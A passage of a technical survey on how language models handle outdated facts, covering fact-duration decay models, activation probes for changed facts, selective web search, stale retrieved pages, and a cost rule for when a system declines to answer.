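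Zhang and Choi's Wikidata training set leaves out such cases because calculating a duration requires a later answer. Its durations are therefore probably too short on average. Their test labels have a related problem because each one records how long the previous answer lasted. The label for the number of episodes of *Touching Evil* is one week, presumably the time between two episodes, even though the series has ended and the count will never change.

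In Karhade's model, the chance that an item lasts longer than *t* is

P(*D* > *t*) = exp(−(*t*/*τ*)^*κ*)

where *τ* sets the time scale and *κ* the effect of age. If *κ* is 1, age makes no difference. If it is above 1, older items are more likely to change, and if it is below 1, they are less likely to.

For all six groups of Wikipedia content that Karhade fitted, *κ* was between 0.17 and 0.35, so content that had already lasted a long time was much more likely to keep lasting. The group that covers main article text has a *τ* of 589 days and a *κ* of 0.329. With these values, the formula gives a new passage a 43% chance of lasting a year and a five-year-old passage a 91% chance of lasting another. Zhang and Choi's formula would use 43% for both.

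Like the news edits, these figures measure changes in text, not how often facts become false. A developer also can't assume that old facts are always safer. For chemotherapy drugs in the patient records, *κ* was 1.48 because the treatment follows a fixed schedule, and officials with fixed terms would be another exception.

Karhade's work also shows when an equal adjustment does damage. In Zhang and Choi's test, every question had the same three-year gap, so an equal cut barely changed the ranking of answers. A database holds facts of many ages, and a single rate of decay lowers the ranking of all the old ones, including those that never change. On artificial data, using one rate for everything reduced a measure of search quality to 0.015, from 0.274 when time was ignored. Karhade had included permanent facts in that data, so some loss was inevitable. Rates fitted to each kind of fact raised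 the score to 0.260, still slightly below the score for ignoring time.

### Newer systems that discount by age

*Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar discount to retrieved passages. It multiplies confidence by exp(−*β* × age), with a different *β* for each type of fact, and also accounts for the source's reliability. The system can decline to answer when confidence in any passage it relies on has fallen too far. That passage may not be the oldest, because confidence in stable facts barely falls with age.

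They tested a simplified version on 897 questions about news, measuring the time between each passage's date and the date the question was about. When the system answered every question, it had retrieved the right passage for 34% of them. At the strictest setting, this rose to 47% of the questions it still answered. The published averages imply that it declined about two-thirds of all questions at this setting, and that it needlessly declined just over half of those for which it had the right passage.

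In another test on the same questions, Syed and colleagues used the decay score to predict whether Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly. The score's AUROC was 0.479, slightly worse than guessing, while the model's own confidence reached 0.556. They emphasise that the score caught 24.6% of the confident but wrong answers, but it flagged 29.4% of all answers, so flagging the same share at random would have caught more. The test was a poor fit for the method, because every passage was already relevant to the question and all of them decayed at the same rate.

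Better estimates of how long facts last may help. *Chronocept* (2025) describes a statement's validity as a probability curve over time, whereas most earlier work treated a statement as either valid or invalid. For each question in RecencyQA, Piryani and colleagues keep the full distribution of the labelling model's repeated replies, as well as the most common reply. A developer could use that distribution as the probabilities in the formula. Because the labels estimate the time until the next change, they may also avoid part of the problem with start dates.

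Estimates for individual questions may not transfer well to other question sets. Mansoor and colleagues compared their half-life rule, which treats all questions in a class alike, with a small neural network that also uses features of the question and the websites. After 24 hours, the pages behind 3.3% of the results the rule reused had changed, compared with 0.1% for the network. But on two question sets from elsewhere, the network approved far fewer stored results for reuse. The rule held up better, and Mansoor and colleagues recommend it for questions unlike those in the training data.

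## Signals of outdated knowledge inside the model

A model's confidence barely reflects whether its answer is outdated, so lowering it for answers that may be outdated requires a separate estimate of how long facts last. Researchers have looked for a better signal in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer.

### Why confidence misses outdated answers

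A model is confident when its training text strongly supports one answer. If thousands of pages written before the cutoff name Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania, the model will name him with high probability. His departure after the cutoff can't lower that probability, because none of those pages reports it. Comparing repeated replies won't reveal that the answer is outdated either if the model names Wolf every time.

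Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how hard such repeated errors are to detect, using questions about trivia and science rather than outdated facts. They sampled 15 more replies to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 agreed with the original answer. One of their detectors was semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between replies. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.52 for self-consistent errors and 0.92 for other errors.

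That failure is almost automatic, since they had selected errors that don't vary. A classifier trained on the model's activations also did worse, with 0.79 against 0.93, which is more informative. Adding a second model's activations raised its score to 0.85, because different models tend to repeat different errors. For outdated answers, a second model would probably help less unless its cutoff was later, since models with similar cutoffs have learned many of the same old facts.

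Uncertainty is also a poor guide to which facts can change at all, as the weak correlations that Pletenev and colleagues measured show.

### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues trained a classifier to detect changed facts directly. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts from Wikidata on heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026, as in "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" A fact counts as changed if the holder in that year took over after the model's cutoff. They used six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

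The classifier is a linear probe, which works as follows.

1. The model answers the question. At the first word of the answer, the researchers record the activations at one layer of the network, a list *h* of a few thousand numbers.
2. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1: score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).
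3. Training adjusts the weights so that changed facts get high scores. The researchers train on 80% of the facts and test on the rest, with all questions about a fact on the same side.

The researchers used only questions about years after the cutoff. If they had included earlier years, the probe could have done well just by detecting the year, since the answer to a question about 2015 can't have changed after a 2022 cutoff. Even among years after the cutoff, answers are more likely to have changed by later years, but the probe seems to rely little on the year in the prompt. When the researchers removed time expressions from a set of test questions, average AUROC fell only from 0.919 to 0.881.

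| Method | Average AUROC for changed facts |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the words of the answer | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy over ten replies | 0.54 |
| Neural network on activations, trained on correctness | 0.55 |
| Linear probe on activations, trained on semantic entropy | 0.56 |
| Neural network on activations, trained on changed facts | 0.82 |
| Linear probe on activations, trained on changed facts | 0.87 |

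The linear probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on the individual models, while the measures of confidence, consistency and correctness all averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. The fairest comparison is between the two neural network rows. Both networks have the same design, so most of the rise from 0.55 to 0.82 must come from training on changes instead of correctness.

An earlier version of the study, *The Geometry of Forgetting*, gave a range of 0.83 to 0.95, but it reported the best-scoring layer for each model. The revised version chooses the layer using only the training facts. The earlier version also claimed that methods based on correctness or uncertainty are unable "by construction" to detect changed facts. It based this partly on the probe's weights being nearly perpendicular to those of probes for correctness and uncertainty, with cosines of at most 0.136. This is weak evidence, because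 even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. A better test removed ten directions related to correctness or uncertainty from the activations, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.006.

#### What the near-chance scores mean

These results leave open whether confidence can help catch outdated answers. The probe targets facts that have changed, whatever the model says about them. In the study, only 28% of the models' wrong answers about changed facts named a former holder, and the rest matched nobody on record. The models also answered only about 15% of the questions about unchanged facts correctly. With so much guessing in both groups, a measure of uncertainty could hardly distinguish changed facts from unchanged ones.

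Uncertainty is better at detecting answers that name someone who had already left by the cutoff. A threshold at the 80th percentile of uncertainty catches 45% of them. The model was more confident in about 31% of these answers than in the median right answer. That share would be 50% if it were as confident in them as in right answers generally. The model is therefore often, but not always, confident in outdated answers. This test didn't cover the simplest outdated answers, which name someone who still held the post at the cutoff, such as Tom Wolf. The model might well be more confident in those.

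### How can a model signal a change it never saw?

A model can't have learned of an event that its training data doesn't cover, so the probe presumably relies on information that predicts change. For example, well before Pennsylvania's election in November 2022, news outlets reported that Governor Wolf could not run again and that Josh Shapiro and Doug Mastriano were campaigning to succeed him. A model could learn from these reports that Wolf would soon leave, and still name him when asked who the governor is. It could also learn more general patterns, such as that football clubs often change coaches.

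There is evidence that models learn which kinds of facts change. They would need this knowledge, among other things, to predict whether their information is outdated. Fierro and colleagues trained linear probes to tell changeable facts from unchangeable ones, and the probes were right 74% to 89% of the time on kinds of facts they hadn't been trained on.

Models also carry a signal of roughly when their training data ends. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and found the year at which the next verb switched from the past tense to the present or future. For 13 base models, this year was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. Giving assistant models a different year in the prompt changed the year they stated in 94.6% of cases, but moved the switch in tense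 to that year in only 1.7%. A general warning that includes the date may therefore barely change the year a model implicitly treats as the present.

A model that represents both how quickly a fact changes and how far the question lies beyond its training data could combine the two to signal that the fact has probably changed. Neither study shows that the probe uses this combination, but Elbadry and colleagues tested a simple formula based on it.

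#### The change-rate baseline

The formula needs no access to the model. Let *ρ* be the number of times per year that the holder changed before the cutoff, *t* the date in the question and *τ* the cutoff. The estimated chance of a change is

*s* = 1 − exp(−*ρ*(*t* − *τ*))

If a club changed coaches eight times in the twelve years before the cutoff, then three years after the cutoff *s* is 1 − exp(−2), or 86%. For a post that changed holders only twice in that time, *s* is 39%.

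On the 92% of questions whose facts had changed at least once before, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.709, higher than any of the measures of confidence or correctness. The probe scored 0.905 on the same questions, and it also scored higher than the baseline on each kind of fact.

| Kind of fact | Change-rate baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Coach | 0.81 | 0.92 |
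| Chair | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Owner | 0.65 | 0.81 |

For the other 8% of questions, the recorded rate is zero, so the baseline gives every fact the same score and its AUROC is 0.5. The probe's AUROC on these questions was 0.777.

The probe must therefore use more than the average rate of change, but this doesn't show that it detects the actual change. The baseline is crude because it ignores how long the current holder had served at the cutoff and has no information about election dates or announced departures. It also wasn't trained on labelled examples, while each probe was trained on roughly 900 to 1,600. A classifier trained on the same labels, but given only the question and the dated history of the post, would be a fairer comparison and might remove much of the difference in performance.

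Two further results fit the view that the probe relies on learned patterns. It works best on facts that often appear near dates in Dolma, a public collection of training text. Its AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. After training on the four kinds of facts above, it also averaged 0.785 on 14 other kinds, such as noble titles and media affiliations.

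### Identical prompts, different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal depends on the model, and they tested this with facts that changed between two models' cutoffs. A coaching change at a club in 2023, for example, would come after Llama 2's cutoff (September 2022) but before Qwen2.5's (June 2024). They gave both models identical prompts and scored each model's activations with its own probe. Across twelve pairs of models, the one with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons.

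This rules out the simplest alternative, that all the probes respond in the same way to some fixed property of the question, such as the club's fame or the kind of post. If they did, the two scores would be about equal.

Learned patterns could still explain the result, because the researchers trained each probe separately, with labels based on that model's own cutoff. For a question about who coaches a club in 2025, more than two years have passed since Llama 2's cutoff, but at most a year and a half since Qwen2.5's. A probe that estimated only the chance of a change over that time would usually give Llama 2 the higher score, even with no information about what happened in 2023.

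Elapsed time explains less when the cutoffs are close together. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have stated cutoffs three months apart, yet the model with the earlier cutoff scored higher in 99.2% of comparisons, on 128 questions. However, separately trained probes don't share a scale, so one probe may give higher scores in general. Comparing the same two models on facts that changed before both cutoffs would show whether it does.

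Another concern is that the comparison of Llama 2 with Qwen2.5 uses 985 questions, while a fifth of the questions about years after Llama 2's cutoff would be only about 400. The probes may partly be repeating labels they learned in training, unless each question was scored by a probe that hadn't trained on that fact.

A stronger test would use a single model and compare facts that changed shortly before its cutoff with facts that changed shortly after, matched for the kind of post, the past rate of change and the year in the question. If the probe could still separate the two groups, general patterns would be a much less likely explanation.

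Such a test would require knowing what the model had learned by its cutoff, and stated cutoff dates can be a very poor guide to this. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on dated US economic facts. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023, the same as Llama 3.1 8B's. *LLMLagBench* found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, because different stages of training add different information. Elbadry and colleagues allowed for an error of up to 12 months in the cutoff by leaving out training facts whose label would depend on it. Average AUROC on an enlarged set with 18 kinds of facts fell only from 0.882 to 0.840. But that allowance is much smaller than the gap of about two and a half years that Qian and colleagues found.

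### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can find information in the activations that hardly affects how the model produces its answer. Elbadry and colleagues found that each layer's contribution to the answer followed almost the same pattern for outdated and invented answers, yet a probe could tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99.

They also removed a direction in the activations that separates outdated answers from correct ones. This changed none of Llama 2's 300 test answers. The main probe uses a different direction, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they removed that one.

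Asking a model what it knows is a poor substitute for a probe, even when the model is much larger. Qian and colleagues had GPT-5 choose a value for each economic fact and separately say whether it knew the value or was guessing. GPT-5 chose correctly for 76% of the facts in their main measure but said it knew only 38%. It also chose correctly for 61% of all the facts on which it said it was guessing. A system that declined whenever GPT-5 said it was guessing would withhold many correct answers.

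### Unanswerable questions: a similar signal

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tests whether activations also reveal that a question has no proper answer. The study doesn't cover outdated facts, but it includes controls that would be useful for the drift probe. It compares three signals in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using two question sets. SelfAware mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no definite answer, and CREPE contains questions from Reddit users, some of which rest on a false premise.

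| Signal | AUROC on SelfAware | AUROC on CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

The activations separate the two groups of questions in SelfAware almost perfectly, but a simple classifier that sees only the words achieves most of that separation, because the groups differ in style and subject. On CREPE, where both groups come from the same source, the activations still do better than the words, but the scores are far lower. The drift probe could likewise do worse on ordinary users' questions than on questions built from Wikidata.

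Wagner then used the probe to decide when to warn the model. When every question came with an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of false premises but also to 57% of sound ones. GPT-4 similarly declined questions about both changed and unchanged facts when given a general warning. When only the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspicious came with the instruction, Llama objected to 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. When a random 35% of questions came with it, the rates were 26% and 20%. A developer could similarly use a drift probe to warn the model only about facts that have probably changed.

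A system can also set one threshold for confidence and another for the probe, and answer only if both scores pass. Llama 3.1 8B had only 16 right answers to preserve. Under the same limits on errors, using both thresholds preserved 12 of them (75%), compared with 5 (31%) for confidence alone.

### Checking the most suspicious answers

Elbadry and colleagues simulated using their probe to choose which answers to check. Each method ranked the test questions, and the simulation supplied the correct answer from Wikidata for the 20% with the highest scores. It therefore tests only how well a method chooses questions. A real search could return an old or irrelevant page.

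| Method | Outdated answers found | Where the fact had never changed before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% |
| Uncertainty about the first word (entropy) | 45% | 44% |
| Change-rate baseline | 49% | 20% |
| Drift probe | 63% | 48% |

A probe trained on correctness found 29%, so access to activations isn't enough without the right training labels. The change-rate baseline did slightly better than entropy and needs only a dated history. The drift probe barely beat entropy where there had been no earlier change.

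Entropy's 45% seems too high for a measure with an AUROC of 0.53. The 80th-percentile threshold also catches 45% of answers naming someone who had left before the cutoff, so the simulation probably counts only answers of that kind.

The study also reports that checking 20% of the answers raised accuracy to 76.5% when the answers were chosen by the drift probe, 73.0% when chosen by entropy and 71.7% when chosen at random. The last figure implies an accuracy of about 65% with no checks. But by the study's own counts, the models can't have averaged more than about 45% on questions about years after their cutoffs, so the simulation must have used an easier set of questions or a different definition of a right answer. The share of outdated answers found is therefore a safer measure than these accuracy figures.

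Elbadry and colleagues didn't test refusals, where the probe's mistakes would do more harm. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are outdated and, as in the simulation, 63% of them are among the 20 answers the probe ranks as most likely to be outdated. If the system declined those 20 questions, it would prevent about six outdated answers but also withhold about 14 others. Some of those 14 would be wrong for other reasons, but withholding the rest would be needless. If the system checked the 20 answers instead, each correct one would lead only to an unnecessary lookup.

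The method is also available to few developers at present, because it needs the model's activations, which companies that offer models through an API generally don't provide. Each model also needs its own probe and labelled facts. The largest model in the study has 9 billion parameters, and the answers were short names, so it is unclear how well a probe would work on a frontier model that writes several paragraphs mixing outdated facts with lasting ones.

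## Searching instead of declining

When a model's information may be old, searching the web is better than declining to answer, if the model can search. For example, if a user asks who governs Pennsylvania, the model can look up the current governor. An update prediction then triggers a search, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary lookup, as in the checking simulation with the drift probe.

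However, searching takes time and money, and a wrong or outdated page can lead the model to replace a correct answer with an incorrect one.

### An early test of selective search

Zhang and Choi tried selective search in 2023 on the 322 SituatedQA questions, with the same two systems whose confidence they had adjusted. T5 first answered each question from memory. Their duration predictor then estimated the chance that this answer had changed in the three years since 2018. If the chance was at least 50%, DPR searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, and its answer replaced T5's.

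| Method | Questions searched | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|---|
| T5, from memory | 0% | 17.4% (56) |
| DPR, searching every time | 100% | 19.6% (63) |
| Search only if a change is at least 50% likely | 45.7% | 20.5% (66) |

Selective search did best, but it beat constant search by only three questions, which could easily be due to chance. More usefully, Zhang and Choi's selective search matched constant search with fewer than half the searches. Searching a random 45.7% of the questions would have produced about 59 right answers, so the predictor probably chose somewhat better than chance.

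All the scores are low because DPR was a weak search system. It got fewer than four in ten questions right even before the facts had changed.

Newer pages also did little to help the system identify which answers to withhold. With the 2021 Wikipedia, DPR's calibration error was 0.370, compared with 0.235 when it used the 2018 copy and its confidence was lowered individually for each question. At the confidence threshold that should have made 55% of the answers correct, only 25.4% were correct. A system with up-to-date pages therefore still needs a way to decide when to decline.

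### What predicts GPT-4o's searches

By 2025, commercial assistants were deciding on their own whether to search. That May, Pletenev and colleagues asked GPT-4o 400 questions through its web interface and recorded when it searched. Half the questions had stable answers and half had answers that could change.

GPT-4o's decisions to search had a correlation of 0.77 with the linguists' labels of stable or changeable, 0.66 with the EG-E5 classifier's predictions, and only 0.20 to 0.36 with measures of uncertainty. If GPT-4o searched for about half the questions, a correlation of 0.77 means its decision matched the label roughly 88% of the time.

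The comparison with uncertainty is limited because the uncertainty scores came from eleven other models, including Llama and Qwen. GPT-4o's own uncertainty may have influenced its searches much more than these scores suggest. The test also doesn't show whether the searches were needed, since most changeable answers haven't changed yet. Searching whenever an answer *could* have changed is still sensible if a search takes little time and money, but declining for the same reason would be far too cautious.

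### Missed searches

A model that searched only for changeable facts would miss stable facts it had never learned. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), which now reports tests from August 2026, measures this gap in four models. One set of 783 questions covered fixed facts from before May 2024, such as who ran a company in a given year. Another set of 288 covered current facts, such as who runs the company now, whose answers had changed after all four models' training cutoffs. The models could search up to twice per question, and the prompt did not encourage them to search.

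| Model | Fixed facts, search off | Fixed facts, search on | Changed facts, search on | Changed facts, separate Google search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |

Without search, GPT-5 got about a quarter of the fixed facts wrong, although all of them predated its cutoff. To decide when to search, a system therefore needs an estimate of whether the model knows the answer as well as an update prediction.

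The models seem fairly good at choosing which questions to answer without searching. When GPT-5-mini chose not to search for a fixed fact, it was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% when it had to answer every question from memory. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 78.6% and 41.4%.

The models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions about changed facts, all of which required a search. They still got 29% to 39% of these questions wrong, so missed searches can't explain most of the errors. Kale attributes most failures to badly worded queries and poor choices of source. The right pages were evidently available, since the same models did much better when a separate system searched Google for them.

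These questions probably made the need to search unusually obvious, because they contained cues such as "currently" and "as of now". The scoring also counts both outdated answers and refusals as wrong, so the results don't show how often the models declined after a search failed.

### Needless searches

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary requests instead of test questions. They sent 1,000 opening messages from conversations donated by users to four current models. For the messages that led to a search, they also collected replies with search turned off. A language model then rated the replies for factual accuracy, with 5 as the top score.

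| Model | Messages searched | Accuracy with search | Same messages, search off | Messages the model didn't search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. Searching made its replies more complete, but less relevant and, on average, slightly less accurate. Many of its searches were therefore probably needless, and some made the answer worse. The ratings are rough, because the automatic judge came within one point of people's ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.

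Because the messages in the last column got the highest scores, Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. But those messages may have been easier. To find missed searches, the researchers would have had to make the models search when answering those messages too and see whether the replies improved. Kale's figures for GPT-5-mini are better evidence, because they cover only one kind of question.

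Developers give assistants instructions about when to search, which could explain the differences between models. Amani and colleagues tested this by swapping instructions between OpenAI models, using versions that other people had reconstructed and published. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched for 634 of the 1,000 messages, and with GPT-5.3-chat's it searched for 478. Giving o4-mini's instructions to GPT-5.3-chat raised its searches only from 140 to 169. Instructions clearly affect how often a model searches, but a developer can't rely on a prompt copied from another model to produce the same rate.

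Models search much less often in everyday use than in this test. In the conversations donated by 613 people, ChatGPT searched in about 6% of its turns and Claude in under 3%. These figures include older models and many turns where a search would be pointless, and the rate has been rising. ChatGPT searched more often for travel questions than for health questions, even though medical advice also goes out of date.

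### When the search returns an old page

A search can also make an outdated answer more likely. To measure this, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and picked out sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model then wrote a question about each change, with the old and the new answer. For instance, the holder of the British royal office of Master of the Horse changed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde.

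This produced 96,124 questions, of which 10,000 were used to test models. The prompt gave the current date and the date of each page, and instructed the model to answer as of the current date or reply "Unsure" if it wasn't sure. Each cell below gives the shares of right answers, "Unsure" replies and wrong answers, in that order. Except in the first row, the prompt also included two irrelevant pages.

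| Pages supplied | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9%, 62%, 29% | 4%, 81%, 15% | 1%, 97%, 2% |
| Current page | 93%, 3%, 4% | 89%, 6%, 5% | 77%, 19%, 4% |
| Current and old pages | 81%, 5%, 15% | 69%, 12%, 19% | 54%, 26%, 20% |
| Old page only | 14%, 5%, 81% | 12%, 10%, 77% | 8%, 23%, 69% |

Without a page, Llama 3.1 70B declined 62% of the questions. With an old page, it declined 5%, and its wrong answers rose from 29% to 81%. For these questions, a search that found nothing would have led to far fewer wrong answers than one that found last month's page.

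This was a hard test of caution, because the old pages were only about one to five months out of date. A model that declined whenever its newest page was a few months old would refuse many questions needlessly. *HoH* can't measure these needless refusals, because all its questions are about facts that did change.

#### What the "Unsure" option cost

The second row does show one kind of needless refusal, answering "Unsure" when the current page contained the right answer. Qwen did this for 19% of the questions.

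Ouyang and colleagues also ran a version that allowed longer answers and left out the instruction to say "Unsure". When Qwen had both the current and the old page, its refusals fell from 26% to 4%, while right answers rose from 54% to 67% and wrong ones from 20% to 29%. With the instruction, then, Qwen gave about nine fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 13 fewer right ones. The difference in answer length may account for some of this. The larger Llama model declined more often without the instruction, so other models may not show the same tradeoff.

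#### Old pages that override correct answers

Most models in *HoH* would not have given the new answer without being shown a page. Ahmed and colleagues studied the more worrying case in which a model answers correctly on its own but switches to a wrong answer after reading an old page. Their full benchmark has 317 reversals of official guidance and rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. For example, the US Supreme Court in 2024 ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

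The table extends their medical result to larger models and other fields. It shows how many correct answers a model lost after it was given one outdated document and told to follow it.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

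Larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly from memory, but when given a single old document, it failed to answer correctly 74 of the 83 medical questions it had previously gotten right. It did better in the other three fields, but on far fewer questions.

This test is severe because it instructs the models to follow the document. Without that instruction, the two small models still lost between 15% and 44% of their correct answers, depending on the field, even though the documents added nothing the models needed.

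Ahmed and colleagues don't report refusals separately, but in their 53-question medical test, Llama 3.1 8B clearly gave the old answer in 32 of its 35 failures, so at most three could have been refusals. As in *HoH*, the old document rarely made the model decline.

### Dates, page order and warnings

*HoH* shows that the order of the pages in the prompt affects how often models answer wrongly. When the prompt contained only the current page and the old one, Qwen gave 34% wrong answers with the current page first and 9% with it last, while its refusals barely changed (24% and 21%). GPT-4o also did better with the current page last, giving 10% wrong answers instead of 17%, but Llama 3.1 70B did worse, giving 14% instead of 6%. A developer can therefore prevent some outdated answers without increasing refusals by changing the page order, but has to test the order for each model. Every prompt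 included dates, so the results don't show how much the dates helped.

Another option is to make the search engine favour recent pages. In *HoH*, an ordinary search put the old page among the top five results for 88% of questions and the current page for 87%. Penalising older pages reduced the first figure to 50%, but it also reduced the second to 70%. A page's age is a weak indicator of whether its facts still hold, so the penalty also removes pages that the model needs.

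Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by a score that weighted recency and similarity to the question equally, plus a small bonus for documents that explicitly replaced earlier ones. They tested this with Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o on medicine and law. With accurate dates, the share of correct answers lost to old documents fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, but it stayed above 50% in all four comparisons. The ranking made little difference when dates were missing, and it never selected the current document when dates were wrong.

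Falsely labelling a document as current can also mislead a model. When the researchers labelled an old document "most current" without telling the model to follow it, Qwen2.5 7B lost 61% of its correct medical answers, compared with 37% without the label. The label had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

In Ahmed and colleagues' work, stating when the old guidance stopped applying helped most, and large models used this information almost perfectly. Few web pages include it, because their writers usually didn't know when the contents would be replaced.

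Neither study compares a general warning about old pages with no warning. The closest evidence is the old-sentence test by Spangher and colleagues, in which a general warning made GPT-4 much more cautious but also led it to decline more than half the questions it should have answered. A warning can probably restore some of the caution a model loses when it reads an old page, but with a similar share of needless refusals.

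### Declining after a search

Declining is still necessary when a model has no search tool, when the search finds nothing relevant, or when the only pages it finds are too old. Of these problems, the model is least likely to notice the outdated pages. Kale found that models became overconfident once they could search, so a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether the pages are recent enough.

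The number of searches may be a better guide. On Kale's fixed facts, GPT-5-mini was right 85.7% of the time after one search and 65.2% after two. For Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 35.1%. Models search again when a question is hard, so the second search presumably didn't cause the errors, but a developer can still use it as a warning sign. About two in three of Haiku's answers after a second search were wrong, so declining at that point would withhold more wrong answers than right ones.

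A developer can also apply the update prediction a second time, measuring elapsed time from the page's date instead of the training cutoff. Zhang and Choi tried this by having DPR answer each question from both the 2018 and the 2021 Wikipedia. They lowered its confidence in the 2018 answer to account for the three-year gap, then kept whichever answer had the higher confidence.

The system answered 19.3% of questions correctly, almost the same as the 19.6% from always using the newer copy. This version saved no searches, because DPR searched both copies every time, and the system could not decline to answer. But a system could use the same calculation to decide whether a single old page is good enough. A month-old article would usually be good enough to show who governs Pennsylvania, but not whether the White House is on lockdown.

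## Weighing an outdated answer against a needless refusal

Once a system has estimated the chance that its answer is outdated, it still needs a threshold above which it declines to answer. A 10% chance may be fine for someone settling a bet about who governs Pennsylvania, but not for someone addressing a legal notice to the governor. The right threshold depends on how much worse an outdated answer is than a needless refusal.

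### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that the available answer is outdated. Suppose a needless refusal costs 1, an outdated answer costs *k*, and a good answer and a correct abstention cost nothing. Answering then costs *kp* on average, because it does harm only if the answer is outdated. Declining costs 1 − *p*, because it does harm only if the answer still holds. Declining is cheaper when

1 − *p* < *kp*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *k*)

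If an outdated answer is four times as bad as a needless refusal, the system should decline once *p*, the probability that its answer is outdated, exceeds 20%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%.

For the official with a fixed four-year term and an unknown start date, the chance that someone else now holds the office grows by 25 percentage points a year. At *k* = 4, a model should therefore stop naming the official about ten months after its training cutoff.

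This is a version of a rule that Chow (1970) derived in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states *Chow's rule* with a penalty of 1 for a mistake and a penalty of *c* for a rejection, whether or not the system's best guess would have been right. The system should reject an input when the probability that its best guess is right is at most 1 − *c*.

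The two rules agree when *c* = 1/(1 + *k*). Adding 1 to the penalties for both answering and declining when the answer is outdated doesn't change which choice has the lower penalty. Declining then always has a penalty of 1, and an outdated answer has a penalty of *k* + 1. Dividing both by *k* + 1 gives Chow's penalties, which are *c* for declining and 1 for a wrong answer.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with *c* = 0.2, a system only has to determine whether its chance of being right exceeds 80%. Whether the chance is 88% or 96% makes no difference. An update predictor can therefore be badly wrong about facts that last for centuries and still be useful, if it puts most facts on the correct side of the threshold.

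Errors near the threshold do matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of satellite and aerial image classification, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class. Similarly, if a predictor underestimates how often coaches change but not how often governors do, a developer could set a lower threshold for questions about coaches.

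Because an answer can also be wrong for reasons other than age, *p* should be the total chance of error, and the system should answer only if its chance of being right is at least *k*/(1 + *k*). Zhang and Choi's discounted confidence estimates the chance of being right. A threshold of 0.5 assumes that a wrong answer and a needless refusal are equally bad. With *k* = 4, the threshold would be 0.8.

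### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models instead set *k* to zero, because "I don't know" earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade every reply as either right or wrong. Under the cost rule, a model taking such a test should decline only if its answer is certain to be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that the governor has changed, the model would score better on average by naming the old one than by declining.

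Developers use accuracy scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model more careful can seem to make it worse. For example, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three-quarters of the set wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

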